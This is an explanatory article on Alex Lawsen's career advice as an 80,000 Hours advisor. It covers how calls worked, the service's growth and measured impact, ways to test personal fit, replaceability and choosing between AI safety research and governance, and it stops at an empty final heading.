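# Alex Lawsen's career advice on AI safety at 80,000 Hours

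## Who is Alex Lawsen, and what did advising at 80,000 Hours involve?

Alex Lawsen is a grantmaker in AI governance who advised people on their careers at 80,000 Hours for about two years, from 2021 to 2023. The nonprofit, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, tries to help people spend those hours on serious global problems. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how they can help others the most and then act on the answer. Most of its users only see its website, podcast or job board, while a much smaller number get a free one-on-one call with an advisor. In *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022), 80,000 Hours offered to help callers decide which problems to work on, compare their options, meet experts and hiring managers, and settle on next steps.

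After a physics degree at Oxford, Lawsen entered teaching through Teach First, a British programme that puts graduates into difficult schools after a couple of weeks' training, and taught mathematics and physics at a specialist sixth-form college in London, for students of about 16 to 18. 80,000 Hours hired Lawsen as an advisor in 2021. By mid-2023 Lawsen was managing its four advisors and had hired two of them. In August 2023 Lawsen moved to Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Alex Lawsen*, Lawsen is now Senior Program Officer, Short Timelines Special Projects, and focuses on how AI companies govern themselves. Lawsen also sits on 80,000 Hours' board, and so is not a disinterested critic of the service.

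A few terms recur throughout Lawsen's advice. Personal fit is how well a particular person would do in a particular job, given their interest and motivation as well as their ability. Career capital is whatever lets someone do more good later, such as skills, credentials, contacts and savings.

Technical AI safety research and AI governance come up constantly. The first is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. The second is work on the laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. For example, a technical researcher might design a test for whether a model deceives its users, and someone in governance might write the rule requiring companies to run it. In *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a public question session in September 2023, Hoskin and fellow advisors described posts in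 technical research labs as very competitive and saw plenty of openings in governance.

AI timelines are a person's probabilities for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. People tend to compress these into one number. Lawsen explained "10-year timelines" as a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. That might break down as 15% in the first three years and 35% in the next seven, with another 25% in the seven after that and the last 25% trailing off over a century.

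### What happened on a call

Advisors went into a call with a few pages of context at best, taken from the applicant's preparation materials, as Lawsen wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about a month after leaving. When training new advisors, Lawsen therefore stressed the opening questions. The advisor should fill the gaps, check the resulting picture with the person, and quickly reach a working model good enough to go on with. The advisor then usually suggested next steps, such as a test to try or something to read, and rarely a plan for the next ten years. Advisors also explained their reasons, which let the person notice when the advisor had misunderstood their situation.

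Lawsen also tried to point out tradeoffs people had missed, for example between living in a certain place and getting a certain job, and then usually left the choice to them.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Lawsen described repeatedly asking a simple question of people who felt they must do good immediately: "What are you trying to achieve?" On reflection, most of them wanted to do the most good across a career, which can call for a different job from the one that does the most good this year. Lawsen had made a similar point to school students. A student talking to a teacher may want to learn or to seem smart, and the two aims call for opposite behaviour, because a student who wants to learn should be willing to ask a question that sounds stupid. Harris and Lawsen (2022), in *Alex Lawsen on his advice for students*, present this as a general habit of working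 out the goal first and then choosing how hard to pursue it.

Lawsen also used a technique from teaching, which was to have people complete the sentence "I'll know I'm doing this well because…" with something they could measure. Someone trying out policy research might write "two people in the field found my summary useful". "Because it's important" doesn't count, as it would still be true if the work were going badly.

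Lawsen took a similar approach to rejection. People would say they had good evidence that they'd never make it in a field, because they had applied for jobs and got none. Lawsen would sympathise, then ask how many jobs they had applied for and how far they had got. Sometimes they had applied for four roles, all very competitive, and had reached the final round for two and the round before that for the others. Lawsen took this as a sign that they hadn't applied for enough jobs, or for ambitious enough ones. These are Lawsen's own descriptions, and transcripts of real calls would be better evidence of how people responded to the questions.

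### Would people tell an advisor the truth?

Questions like these only help someone who answers them honestly, and in 2023 a forum user suggested that many people wouldn't. Advisors make valuable introductions and pass names to hiring organisations, so a caller who disagrees with the advice may decide it is safer to keep quiet. The user had reason to think an advisor's impression could matter. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Habiba Islam, an advisor already on the team when Lawsen joined, described compiling shortlists for employers by searching the organisation's contacts database and sometimes asking the other advisors for recommendations.

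Lawsen replied with a stronger version of the user's worry, that someone might convince an advisor they'd love a certain role, or care deeply about a certain cause, purely because they expected this to win the best recommendations and introductions. Advice based on such a story would probably be bad for that person, and harmful if they followed it to the letter. But Lawsen thought advisors were quite hard to mislead, and could usually tell when someone was saying what they thought the advisor wanted to hear, especially out of embarrassment or low confidence. In those cases, the remedy was to reassure the person. Lawsen argued that past a certain point, the responsibility is no longer the advisor's. Lawsen also said that advisors spent far more time relieving people of pressure than applying it, but granted that the people who said so were a selected group.

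This seems fair as a view about blame, but it is weaker on how often the problem occurs, because an advisor who has been fooled doesn't know it. The safeguards Lawsen listed mostly address other problems. The team recorded the great majority of calls, with permission, and colleagues listened to many of them; Lawsen alone gave substantive feedback on more than 100. That should catch an advisor who says something false, overconfident or insensitive, but it won't catch a caller who is pretending, since the colleague hears the same conversation. The later follow-up surveys look more promising because people could answer them anonymously. The form sent straight after a call didn't allow this, as the timing could identify the person. Lawsen had also worked with effective altruism's community health staff on preventing harm from introductions, which sometimes meant stopping them.

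The user was reassured about Lawsen's time in charge but asked whether the practices would continue after Lawsen left. In a reply collected in *All of alex lawsen's Comments + Replies*, Lawsen expected the team's attitude to change little, gave much of the credit to its director, Michelle Hutchinson, and mentioned keeping a small voluntary role that included giving feedback on calls.

### How many people it reached, and with what effect

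The service grew quickly in these years. The figures below come from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025, except for the third row, which is calls divided by applications.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

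Earlier statements don't quite match these numbers. At the start of 2022, the organisation said it spoke to about half of applicants. In its two-year review, 80,000 Hours (2023) said it held three times as many calls in 2022 as in 2020, while the table shows five times as many. 80,000 Hours warns in the later review that changes in tracking have altered some old figures, so the table is probably the better guide.

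Advisors couldn't keep up with applications because each call took a lot of work. One advisor in the session Hoskin led estimated 2.25 hours per person, including preparation, notes, introductions and emails, and about 400 calls a year for a full-time advisor. That comes to about 900 hours, roughly half a working year, not counting time spent keeping up with the job market. 80,000 Hours also rejected a growing number of applicants. Among the few users who told the organization that the service had harmed them, the most common reason was feeling demotivated after being rejected.

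People who got a call rated its usefulness highly, with yearly averages between 5.88 and 6.03 out of 7 from 2020 to 2024, even as the service expanded, according to the same 80,000 Hours review. It is much harder to tell whether the calls changed people's careers. The most detailed evidence appears to date from 2020, the year before Lawsen arrived, when 175 of the more than 800 people ever advised answered a user survey. According to 80,000 Hours, about half of them said advising had been important in taking a job or changing career, and 26% called it the most important of the organisation's services for that change. But 37% didn't mention their call at all. Islam pointed out that people whose careers had changed were more likely to answer, so the true proportions are presumably lower.

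80,000 Hours also tried to measure the impact of advising in a unit called the DIPY, or "discounted impact-adjusted peak year". One DIPY is a year of important, high-quality work by someone at their peak, set to be worth about as much as a year of the staff's own work. Staff interviewed people about their career changes, estimated how likely each change would have been without 80,000 Hours, and marked down what people claimed. If a caller reported a 90% chance that they'd be doing something else without the organisation, staff would typically enter something like 30%. They estimated that advising produced four to five DIPYs for each year an advisor worked. On that estimate, advising was worth several times what went into it, though Islam said the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. If it was ten times too high, advising was worth less than what went into it.

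Nobody repeated the exercise for 2021 and 2022. Replying to questions about the two-year review, staff at 80,000 Hours explained that DIPYs lag by years, take hundreds of hours to compile and depend on judgement calls that raters often disagree about. They also thought the whole organisation's cost-effectiveness per staff member had fallen since 2020, but didn't know by how much. A rougher count comes from the 2022 user survey, which found 266 people who had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. They most often credited the website. Although the growth in calls under Lawsen is well documented, almost nothing is known about how many careers those calls changed.

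In 2023, some users complained that the calls just told everyone to go into AI safety. The advisors had no statistics on this, but said they were more likely to steer people towards AI safety than away from it and wouldn't push anyone who wasn't interested. The organisation has since moved further towards AI safety. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that its proactive effort would go towards helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. By mid-2025, the advising team had raised its bar for applicants, which cut calls by about 20%, and had begun offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

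### The interview on ten career mistakes

Lawsen gave the fullest advice in the 2023 interview with Rodriguez, recorded while Lawsen still managed the advisors and released after the move to Open Philanthropy. They discuss ten mistakes, seven of which Rodriguez admitted to making. Two of the ten are trying things too timidly to find out whether they suit you and rushing into AI work because AGI may be near.

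Lawsen wrote the list after noticing patterns that were unusually common among people like those the team advised, and wanted to reach people the service had no room for. It is an experienced advisor's impression of a rather unusual group, not the result of a survey or a count of calls. Lawsen later wrote that the mistakes are much more common among people who read a lot of effective altruist material and spend time with others who do, and that such people are only a small fraction of the website's readers. Lawsen also suspected some projection, because several of the mistakes seemed to stem from a moral perfectionism that Lawsen and Rodriguez both felt strongly, and it is easy to assume that other people have the same reasons as oneself.

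The word "mistake" bothered Lawsen a little because it can sound like an accusation. Many of the callers Lawsen had in mind weren't at fault. They had followed advice meant for somebody else, or needed to hear the opposite of what most people need to hear. Lawsen considered calling the ten items "adjustments to our advice", but kept "mistakes" because Lawsen thought the word was accurate for most of them.

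Near the end, Rodriguez observed that hearing the same view from twenty people in one community can push someone further each time, even though it is almost a single data point. Lawsen warned that this applies to the influence of 80,000 Hours, their own employer. A person might discuss a career decision with four friends when all five have listened to the same podcast and taken advice from the same team. If they hear the same advice five times, they may treat it as five independent pieces of evidence. Nobody asks them whether the opinions are independent, but if someone did, they would probably say the opinions were highly correlated.

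Suppose one informed opinion doubles the odds that a piece of advice is right. If the odds start even, five people who reached the same view separately would raise them to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If all five were repeating one podcast, the odds would rise only to 2 to 1, or about 67%, the same as after hearing from the first friend.

Lawsen thought friends in such a group also find it hard to correct each other, partly because English has no neat way to say "I agree with you, but less strongly". If one person puts the chance of something at 90% and a friend says it's less likely than that, a bystander can't tell whether the friend means 75% or 10%. Lawsen wasn't sure how widespread any of this was. But the problem applies to the interview itself, which Lawsen closed by asking listeners not to adopt its conclusions merely because someone on a podcast sounded confident and smart.

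## How can someone find out whether a kind of work suits them?

Lawsen usually told people to try the work they were considering, or something close to it, because they would learn fairly little about whether they'd be good at a job by reading about it. But many of them were already trying things in a way that could never clearly show whether the work suited them.

### Trying hard enough to fail

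A test of whether a kind of work suits you only counts if you can describe a result that would make you stop. People avoid such a result by holding some effort back, so that they can blame the missing effort if things go badly. In the 2023 80,000 Hours interview, Lawsen called this "not trying hard enough to fail". Lawsen did it with exams, as a teenager and at university, by preparing less than classmates did. A good mark then left open the possibility that a real effort would have produced an astonishing one. That thought is comfortable, but someone who clings to it never rules anything out, and may never get round to work they'd be better at.

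Rodriguez had done something similar at work. After a trial for a research job at 80,000 Hours ended without an offer, Rob Wiblin, who had worked with Rodriguez on the trial, suggested finding another research job and trying really hard to excel at it. If that didn't work, it would be valuable information. Rodriguez got a job at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, but hid early drafts in case colleagues noticed bad research, and delayed publishing to avoid critical comments. The research went pretty well. Lawsen pointed out that a capable person who works hard and shows nobody the early stages will reliably produce something acceptable, so nobody will suggest trying another job, even if one would suit them better.

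Early-career people often make the mistake more slowly. Someone who might want to write for a living drafts a few pieces, shares almost none of them, and after two years still has no idea how good their writing is. Someone else reads about a new field for two hours a week. Lawsen thought this was a fine way to start, since it shows whether they want to read more. But if they do and just carry on, they'll be no closer to a decision six months later. Hardly anyone knows how much progress to expect from two hours a week, so they can't tell whether they're doing well.

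Lawsen preferred a planned sprint, in which you set aside a weekend, try the work itself and see how far you get. Reading for two hours a week for six months takes 52 hours, which is enough time to write five ten-hour reports. Unlike reading, writing reports produces something other people can judge.

Lawsen took the idea of a ten-hour report from a forum post about biosecurity, which is work on preventing pandemics and biological attacks. *List of Short-Term (<15 hours) Biosecurity Projects to Test Your Fit* suggests projects that need only a computer, such as a two-page review of one country's biosecurity policy. The review takes about five hours of reading, and the writer should get feedback before spending more than 15 hours in total. In Lawsen's version, you work five hours a day across a weekend and then send the report to a few people who can say whether it's nonsense. Even before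 they reply, you have some idea of how a whole week of that work would feel. A commenter on the post suggested an easier test for policy work, which is to follow a parliamentary debate and see if you can stay awake. People who don't want to plan their own weekend can sometimes join an organized one. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has advertised a weekend of building projects on AI and biology, with expert feedback on the Sunday.

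A badly designed test can put people off work they'd be good at. Rodriguez gave the example of someone who tries an independent research project, struggles to stay motivated alone and gives up on research, even though the job they wanted would have come with a manager. Lawsen agreed, and suggested asking beforehand whether you'd enjoy a weekend sprint on any subject. Someone who has never done a timed exercise longer than an hour may well feel tired after 90 minutes, whatever the subject, so Lawsen would have them finish the weekend before deciding whether the work suits them. It would also help to copy the conditions of the real job, for example by asking a friend to set the question and check on progress each evening.

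### Why "going fine" isn't enough

Lawsen wanted people to look for work they excelled at and enjoyed excelling at. If they settle for the first thing that goes fine, they may never find out that they'd have been great at something else. Suppose someone could try three kinds of work, each with a one in four chance of being an excellent fit. They have a 25% chance of finding an excellent fit if they stop at the first because it goes acceptably, and about a 58% chance if they keep going until they find one.

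Such a high bar is hard on people who rarely feel they're doing well at anything. Lawsen advised them to give a lot of weight to feedback from managers and coworkers, since they might otherwise miss signs that they are excelling. Lawsen also thought anyone without a fallback should arrange one before attempting something this ambitious. Rodriguez, for example, tried out as a podcast host with the option of returning to editing and research work if it went badly.

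### What job applications show

In *Don't think, just apply (usually)*, Michael and Akash recommend testing fit by applying for real jobs ahead of reading or doing independent projects. Applicants see what the work tests involve, learn how far they get, and might end up with a job. Michael and Akash think applicants can learn little from one rejection but more from many rejections for the same type of role.

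As with the caller who had four near misses, Lawsen didn't think a few rejections showed much, and he regarded even five at the first stage as mostly noise. He thought someone in that position should have a friend check their CV for a spelling mistake or a similarly silly error, then apply for many more roles before deciding they need experience first.

Whether five rejections are mostly bad luck depends on how often a suitable applicant would pass the first stage. An applicant with a 20% chance of passing each time would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. With a 40% chance, that would happen only 8% of the time, so five rejections would be at least a mild warning. Twenty failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, because even an applicant with a 20% chance would have only about a 1% chance of failing that many times. Rodriguez suggested that 20 applications without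 getting very far might be a reasonable point to give up on a type of role. Lawsen agreed, at least about giving up on moving into it right now, but said the right number varies by field and could be ten or far more than 20.

Lawsen suggested that people looking for work think of their applications as a pyramid. A decent share, but less than half, should reach the second stage, less than half of those should reach the third, and so on. Getting through much more often suggests that someone could aim higher. The numbers below are illustrative, with four stages and the same pass rate at each.

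| Pass rate at each stage | Left after stage 1, per 100 applications | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Offers | Applications per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 16 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.56 | 39 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 123 |

A small drop in the pass rate more than doubles the work, because the rate applies four times per application. These figures are also averages, and someone who passes half the time and makes 16 applications still has a 36% chance of getting no offer. Michael and Akash suggest that job seekers make about 20 applications a year, though they admit the number feels made up. At a 40% pass rate, someone who did that would have about a 60% chance of getting no offer that year.

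All this takes a lot of time. Michael and Akash put the first form at 30 minutes to two hours, so 39 of them would take roughly 20 to 80 hours, not counting work tests. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, an applicant who had already done about four work tests said they lost the motivation to apply for an exciting role because it required a seven-hour test, even though the test was paid. Lawsen's pyramid can reassure people that their rejections are part of a sensible plan, but it doesn't reduce the time the plan takes.

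### Would someone else do the job just as well?

Some people don't apply because they think they're replaceable. They reason that if someone else would have taken the job, they would add only the difference between their work and that person's.

The argument makes most sense for medicine. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* estimates that a UK doctor saves about 70 lives on average over a career, but an extra doctor would save fewer. Medical schools also have a fixed number of places. Lawsen explained that if you turn one down, the world doesn't lose a doctor, because the place goes to someone slightly worse at entrance exams.

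80,000 Hours promoted the idea of replaceability in its early years. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), co-founder Benjamin Todd apologised for sometimes presenting it too simply, and worried that it had discouraged people from taking jobs in high-impact organisations. The argument shows that your real impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and a big impact would still be big if it were halved.

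Lawsen gave several reasons not to worry about being replaceable when the other strong candidates for a job care about the same problem. One is that the best candidate may be far better than the next, because some jobs need many skills that multiply each other's effect. If output were the product of five skills, someone 20% better than the runner-up at each would produce about two and a half times as much.

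Lawsen also cited Wiblin's spreadsheet models, published in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). They draw imaginary applicants at random and compare the best two. The gap between them shrinks as more people apply if ability is spread like height, but it can grow if ability is spread more like income, with a few people far ahead. A bigger pool contains more good runners-up, but it's also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and the second effect is larger if ability varies enough. In that case, the top candidate in a crowded round is harder to replace than one in a small round.

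This shows what could happen, but Wiblin was very unsure which pattern fits real jobs. Some evidence suggested that even doctors' output is spread more like height. Mistakes in judging applicants also shrink the gap between the person hired and the runner-up. The gap is much smaller when an employer hires ten people at once, because it is then the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants. Lawsen was more convinced by hiring managers' reports of large gaps, and had seen the same when hiring. But hiring managers rarely see how the runner-up would have done in the job.

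Lawsen gave more weight to what happens to the person you displace. In a job that attracts people who want to do good, the runner-up is probably capable and will do something else useful. Suppose your work in the job would be worth 10 units and the runner-up's would be worth 8. If you take the job and the runner-up does other work worth 6, you add 8 units, which is the 2-unit difference between you in the job plus the 6 from the runner-up's other work.

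Arden Koehler challenged this part of the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, a discussion that Lawsen recommended. If there are only a hundred good roles and you take the last one, the person you displace has nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that this would make you more replaceable, but said they could always earn money and donate some of it. If their donations were worth only 1 unit, the gain in the example would fall from 8 to 3. The objection seems logically right to me, and how much it matters depends on how many good jobs are open in the field then.

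Lawsen admitted that the effects quickly become hard to trace, since the displaced person may displace someone else. People can more easily apply for the jobs where they'd do the most good and let employers choose. Rodriguez added, and Lawsen agreed, that applicants know little about the other candidates and may underrate themselves, while hiring managers can see the whole pool. Lawsen also thought employers shouldn't be too shy about approaching people in good jobs. Hutchinson was running the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre, when someone suggested trying advising, and Lawsen thought the move had worked out well.

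Lawsen made an exception for someone with two offers that seem about equally good for them and for the world. They can ask each employer how close the other candidates were, or how hard the job would be to fill. If one employer has three strong candidates just behind them, and the other has searched for nine months without finding anyone else good enough, they should take the second job. This only works if both employers are equally open.

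### Deciding, committing and reviewing

Once people have a job, they may keep wondering whether there's a better one. Rodriguez had worked for six or seven years without staying in any job longer than 12 months, partly because each new opportunity seemed more important than the current one. People who switch this often don't get much practice at anything. Lawsen also met many people who stayed in jobs that seemed great but felt terrible about it and spent their energy looking for other jobs.

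Lawsen's solution was to consider the options seriously, pick the one that seemed best, and stick with it for a fixed period before looking again. Lawsen treated this as a strong default that allowed exceptions. If someone suggested another job, Lawsen could say that the next review was a couple of years away and that the person would have to work hard to bring it forward. Some people who feel guilty about staying might do better with a firm promise than with a default.

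Lawsen compared this to rowing. A rower faces backwards and can't see where the boat is going. A rower who turned round and pushed the oars while holding a map and compass would stay on course but move very slowly. One who rows hard for a minute, then stops to check the direction, will drift a little but still get there first.

The same rule is meant to help people who research careers for so long that they never start one. Lawsen advised them to decide in advance how much information to gather. Someone new to a field might think for a day, try it for a week, and then decide whether to give it another three weeks. Later in a career, the periods should be longer. Lawsen guessed that pure information-gathering should very rarely take even 20% as long as the work itself, and usually much less. For a two-year job, 20% would be nearly five months. Rodriguez once spent a month deciding about a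 12-month role, about 8% as long, which Lawsen thought reasonable for someone who was mostly continuing with their existing job.

When 80,000 Hours posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked whether frequent switching might be worth it if each move made someone ten times more effective and they eventually settled down. Lawsen agreed that this would obviously be good, but said that almost anything in the interview would look good on such generous assumptions.

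The commenter also suggested that Lawsen could have justified spending a day a week exploring, if it meant reaching Open Philanthropy a year or two sooner. A day a week for two years takes about 0.4 years of work, so if it brought the move forward by a year, it would be worthwhile as long as the new job was at least 40% more valuable than the old one. But nobody knows in advance that the search will find such a job. Lawsen thought it would have been a huge mistake, and hadn't been looking when the Open Philanthropy job came up. Partway through that hiring process, Lawsen brought forward a review planned for winter 2023, and so had considered some alternatives by the time the offer came. A strict ban on considering other jobs would have ruled this out. Michael and Akash go further and suggest that people apply for about five things a year even when they don't plan to leave. That may suit someone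 who can forget about an application once it's sent, but probably not the people Lawsen had in mind.

The commenter's last objection was that people are often bad at considering alternatives, so limiting the time they spend on it doesn't solve the problem, but talking to an advisor might. Lawsen said that seeking input from others was excellent advice. Before moving to Open Philanthropy, Lawsen wrote and shared a document about the decision and discussed it with Lawsen's partner, close friends, and current and prospective managers. Lawsen also had advising-style conversations with three people, but didn't ask an 80,000 Hours advisor for a session because that would have put a colleague in a really hard position.

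## Which path should someone choose, and which skills should come first?

A trial only helps someone who has picked something sensible to try. Many people chose straight from 80,000 Hours' list of career paths, which the organisation ranked by how much good it expected each to do. Technical AI safety research was then at the top, and some readers concluded that they had to do it. Lawsen and Rodriguez began their 80,000 Hours interview by discussing this mistake.

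### "Technical or nothing"

Lawsen thought some people correctly ruled themselves out of technical work, but then wrongly decided that they had nothing to offer. Lawsen guessed that people associate intelligence with mathematical and scientific ability more than with the other talents that make someone great at a job. A ranked list of jobs doesn't work as a set of instructions, because people are good at different things and can't be ranked from best to worst at everything. Someone who would hate a job also may not be able to force themselves to do it for more than a couple of years.

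People with technical talent make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Lawsen described an excellent programmer who writes code so fast that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, doesn't speed them up. They hear that nobody can make progress on AI safety without working out the whole problem from first principles, so they try to become a theorist. Theory is closer to philosophy, and they're much worse at it. Lawsen wouldn't say whether engineering or theory was more valuable on average, because this person is very unlikely to be equally good at both.

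In the comments on 80,000 Hours' forum post of the interview, the person who had defended frequent job changes also suggested adding a warning to the site's AI safety pages. Lawsen replied that the site already had plenty. The second paragraph of its page on pressing problems was entirely caveat, and its AI page recommended the work only to people "well-placed to contribute". Lawsen thought more caveats might just be patronising. The commenter said they mostly skipped caveats like these because they read like politeness, and would rather the site explained how its advice could do a reader more harm than good. That seems better, since a general statement of uncertainty doesn't help readers recognise when they are an exception to the advice. Readers kept making the mistake of assuming that it applied to them. Yadav, a forum user looking back on being a student, warned others how easy it is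 to default to the listed careers, and someone replied that they had once found it soothing to think that following the "right" path would maximise their impact.

The list also changes faster than people can retrain. In August 2024, AI governance and policy moved from second to first, swapping places with technical research. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gave several reasons, including a large increase in governance jobs, governments that were more willing to act, and industry lobbying against regulation. Few of these reasons concern a particular reader's abilities, and the organisation still expected technical research to be the best option for many people if it suited them. Someone who left policy for machine learning in 2023 because of the ranking would have lost that reason about a year later.

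### Does fit matter more than the path?

Lawsen's main claim was that, for someone who could plausibly be great at several things, how well each one suits them matters far more than which is best on average. Whether this is true depends on how much the paths differ in value. Suppose your contribution is a path's average value multiplied by how good you'd be at it. If theory is worth twice as much as engineering but you'd be three times as good at engineering, you'd contribute more as an engineer. But if theory were worth ten times as much, you'd contribute more as a theorist, even a fairly poor one.

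Now suppose there are five paths, and the top one is worth twice as much as each of the others. Everyone has a one in four chance of being excellent at any given path, which means achieving five times as much there as they otherwise would. About 51% of people would then do more good outside the top path, because they aren't excellent at it but are excellent at something else. With only one alternative, the figure would be 19%. The list would therefore be a bad guide to where to end up when there are several alternatives. But it would still be a good guide to what to test first, because someone who knew nothing about their own abilities should start with the top path, where they would do twice as much good on average as in any other.

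This assumes that being good at one thing doesn't make someone more likely to be good at another. Lawsen accepted that abilities are somewhat correlated, and thought an amazing physicist would probably make a better theoretical chemist than the average person. The more closely abilities are correlated, the fewer people should leave the top path.

The argument also depends on excellent people achieving far more than decent ones. Lawsen thought this was especially true in technical AI safety, which had plenty of people who were pretty good at maths and programming but too few who were great at a specific role. Rodriguez worried that listeners would hear this as "only geniuses can help". Lawsen answered that fit isn't only a matter of ability, so someone who isn't great at one thing may well be great at another.

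Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, makes a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a collection of past interviews. Karnofsky thinks the differences you can predict between paths usually matter no more than the differences in how good you'll be at them. But Karnofsky admits it's hard to have well-justified beliefs about careers, and mostly relies on asking people who are doing great things how they got there. This method leaves out people who became excellent at something but never found a way to do much good with it.

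Lawsen's claim is most convincing when all the paths are fairly valuable. The programmer's two options were both important jobs in AI safety. If one of them had been designing slot machines, no plausible advantage in fit would have made it the better choice. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* now gives much the same advice, telling readers to start with a broad list of high-impact options and then choose based on personal fit.

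People also need a way to tell what suits them, and their existing interests aren't a very good guide. The introduction to a reading from Todd's careers book cites a correlation of only about 0.19 between how well a job matches someone's interests and how satisfied they are with it, which would mean that interests account for about 4% of the variation in satisfaction. This is a reason not to choose between paths by asking which sounds more interesting, but it doesn't count against Lawsen's signs of a good fit, such as enjoying the work and learning quickly, because people discover those by trying the job.

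### Research or policy?

Lawsen doesn't seem to have publicly compared technical research with policy work as careers. Lawsen later moved into governance, but that doesn't show which path others should choose. The argument about fit suggests how to approach that choice.

Some requirements rule people out. Most federal jobs in American AI policy require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. The path's ranking doesn't matter to a British reader who can't get such a job. Political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject knowledge, and many roles depend on which party holds power. The hours are often long and job security is low. People in these jobs also have to accept that they may never know whether a policy they helped to pass did any good, which would bother some researchers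 a lot, especially those who like being able to rerun an experiment.

Someone who could do either should probably try both, and Karnofsky suggests judging the results by your progress. After a year in government, for example, colleagues can usually tell you whether you're moving up at a good rate or stalling, even if they don't share your views about AI. He advises people early in their careers to choose between broad skills, such as research, communication or getting things done in a bureaucracy, before choosing between causes. You keep the skill if you later change your mind about the cause.

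The paths also overlap. 80,000 Hours changed its ranking partly because of growing enthusiasm for technical AI governance, in which people use technical expertise to shape policy, for example by working out how to test models for dangerous capabilities. A good engineer who likes persuading people might be better suited to that work than to a research lab.

### Deciding what to aim for

When Lawsen taught maths, some students who were struggling with their workload were doing every piece of homework twice, once to solve the problems and again to copy the answers out beautifully. In 80,000 Hours' *Know what you're optimising for* (2022), Lawsen used this as an example of effort spent on the wrong thing. Lawsen's advice in the article is to consider trying unusually hard for something you care about, and to check that it's what you really want.

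The callers who felt they must do good immediately were making the same kind of mistake. In the interview, Lawsen compared them to a lottery winner who plans to give away a million pounds at £1,000 a year. The winner should think about how to do the most good with the whole million, which might mean spending the first few thousand on researching where to give the rest.

A career works in a similar way. Someone who expects to work for 40 years could spend the first three purely on training and still do more good overall, if the training made each of the other 37 years just over 8% more valuable. People readily accept this trade-off for university, which Lawsen compared to a job with a negative salary. Yet after graduating, they often dismiss a job at an ordinary company that would teach them a lot, because it does no good directly. The calculation assumes that later years will be worth as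 much as early ones, which someone who expects AGI soon may doubt.

Lawsen also met people who wanted too many things from one job. Only about one in 16 jobs will be above average in four unrelated ways. He imagines someone considering a clean-technology start-up because it would help with climate change, might make them rich enough to donate a lot, and would teach them something. If they mainly hope to donate, they should look for the start-up most likely to succeed, whatever it makes, but if they mainly want to learn, they may learn much more at another company.

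Lawsen illustrated the case for a single goal with a model of the job market. Each job gets one score for interest and one for salary. Most people in the model care about the two equally, so competition for a job depends on the sum of its scores. You care three times as much about interest, so you triple that score before adding the salary score. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Interest | Salary | Competition (interest + salary) | Value to you (3 × interest + salary) |
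|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 26 |

The first three jobs are equally hard to get, but the most interesting one is worth the most to you. Each time you trade a point of salary for a point of interest, the job's value to you rises by two points and the competition stays the same. The last job is easier to get than the balanced one and still better for you. In his own version, Lawsen plotted many jobs, removed the most competitive 10% and the half that this person would like least, and found that the best remaining jobs were very interesting and badly paid.

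Lawsen acknowledged that real preferences aren't this simple. A salary of 2 may not cover the rent, so it makes sense to set a minimum and stop worrying about pay above it. The model also depends on your competitors wanting something different from you. That may not be true in AI safety, where many applicants have read the same advice and want the same unusual things. Someone who cares about impact more than most people do has an advantage in the general job market, but may have none when applying to a well-known safety organisation.

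The advice reverses when the things you care about multiply together. Scores of 9 and 3 multiply to 27, while 6 and 6 multiply to 36, so it's better to be balanced. Lawsen's main example was health, which affects everything else you do. Someone who becomes 50% more productive per hour, but is so exhausted that they can work only half as many hours, gets 25% less done. Lawsen worried that the article might make burnout more likely and told readers to put looking after themselves first. Improving at one thing also gets harder as you get better at it, and at some point it makes sense to start on a second. Becoming extremely good at two skills can be easier than becoming world-class at one, and the combination may be rarer.

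### Keeping options open

Someone who takes the long view can spend years preparing for a big impact that never comes. One person Lawsen advised called themselves "an option value addict". Option value is the worth of being able to choose something later, and it depends on how likely you are to choose it. For example, some people keep quiet on social media in case they ever want to run for office or join an intelligence agency, but that sacrifice gains you little if you have no intention of working in government.

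Teenagers have better reason to keep their options open, since they know less about which ones they'll use. In the 2022 student interview with Harris, Lawsen suggested that British pupils, who have to drop most of their subjects at 16, list seven or eight subjects they might want to study at university, and then look for a combination of school subjects that doesn't rule any of them out. Lawsen also urged students not to spend the next ten years aiming only at one of 80,000 Hours' priority paths. They might be 15 or 20 years from doing their most important work, and other things could matter more by then. The change in the rankings two years later was a small example of this.

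### What to learn first

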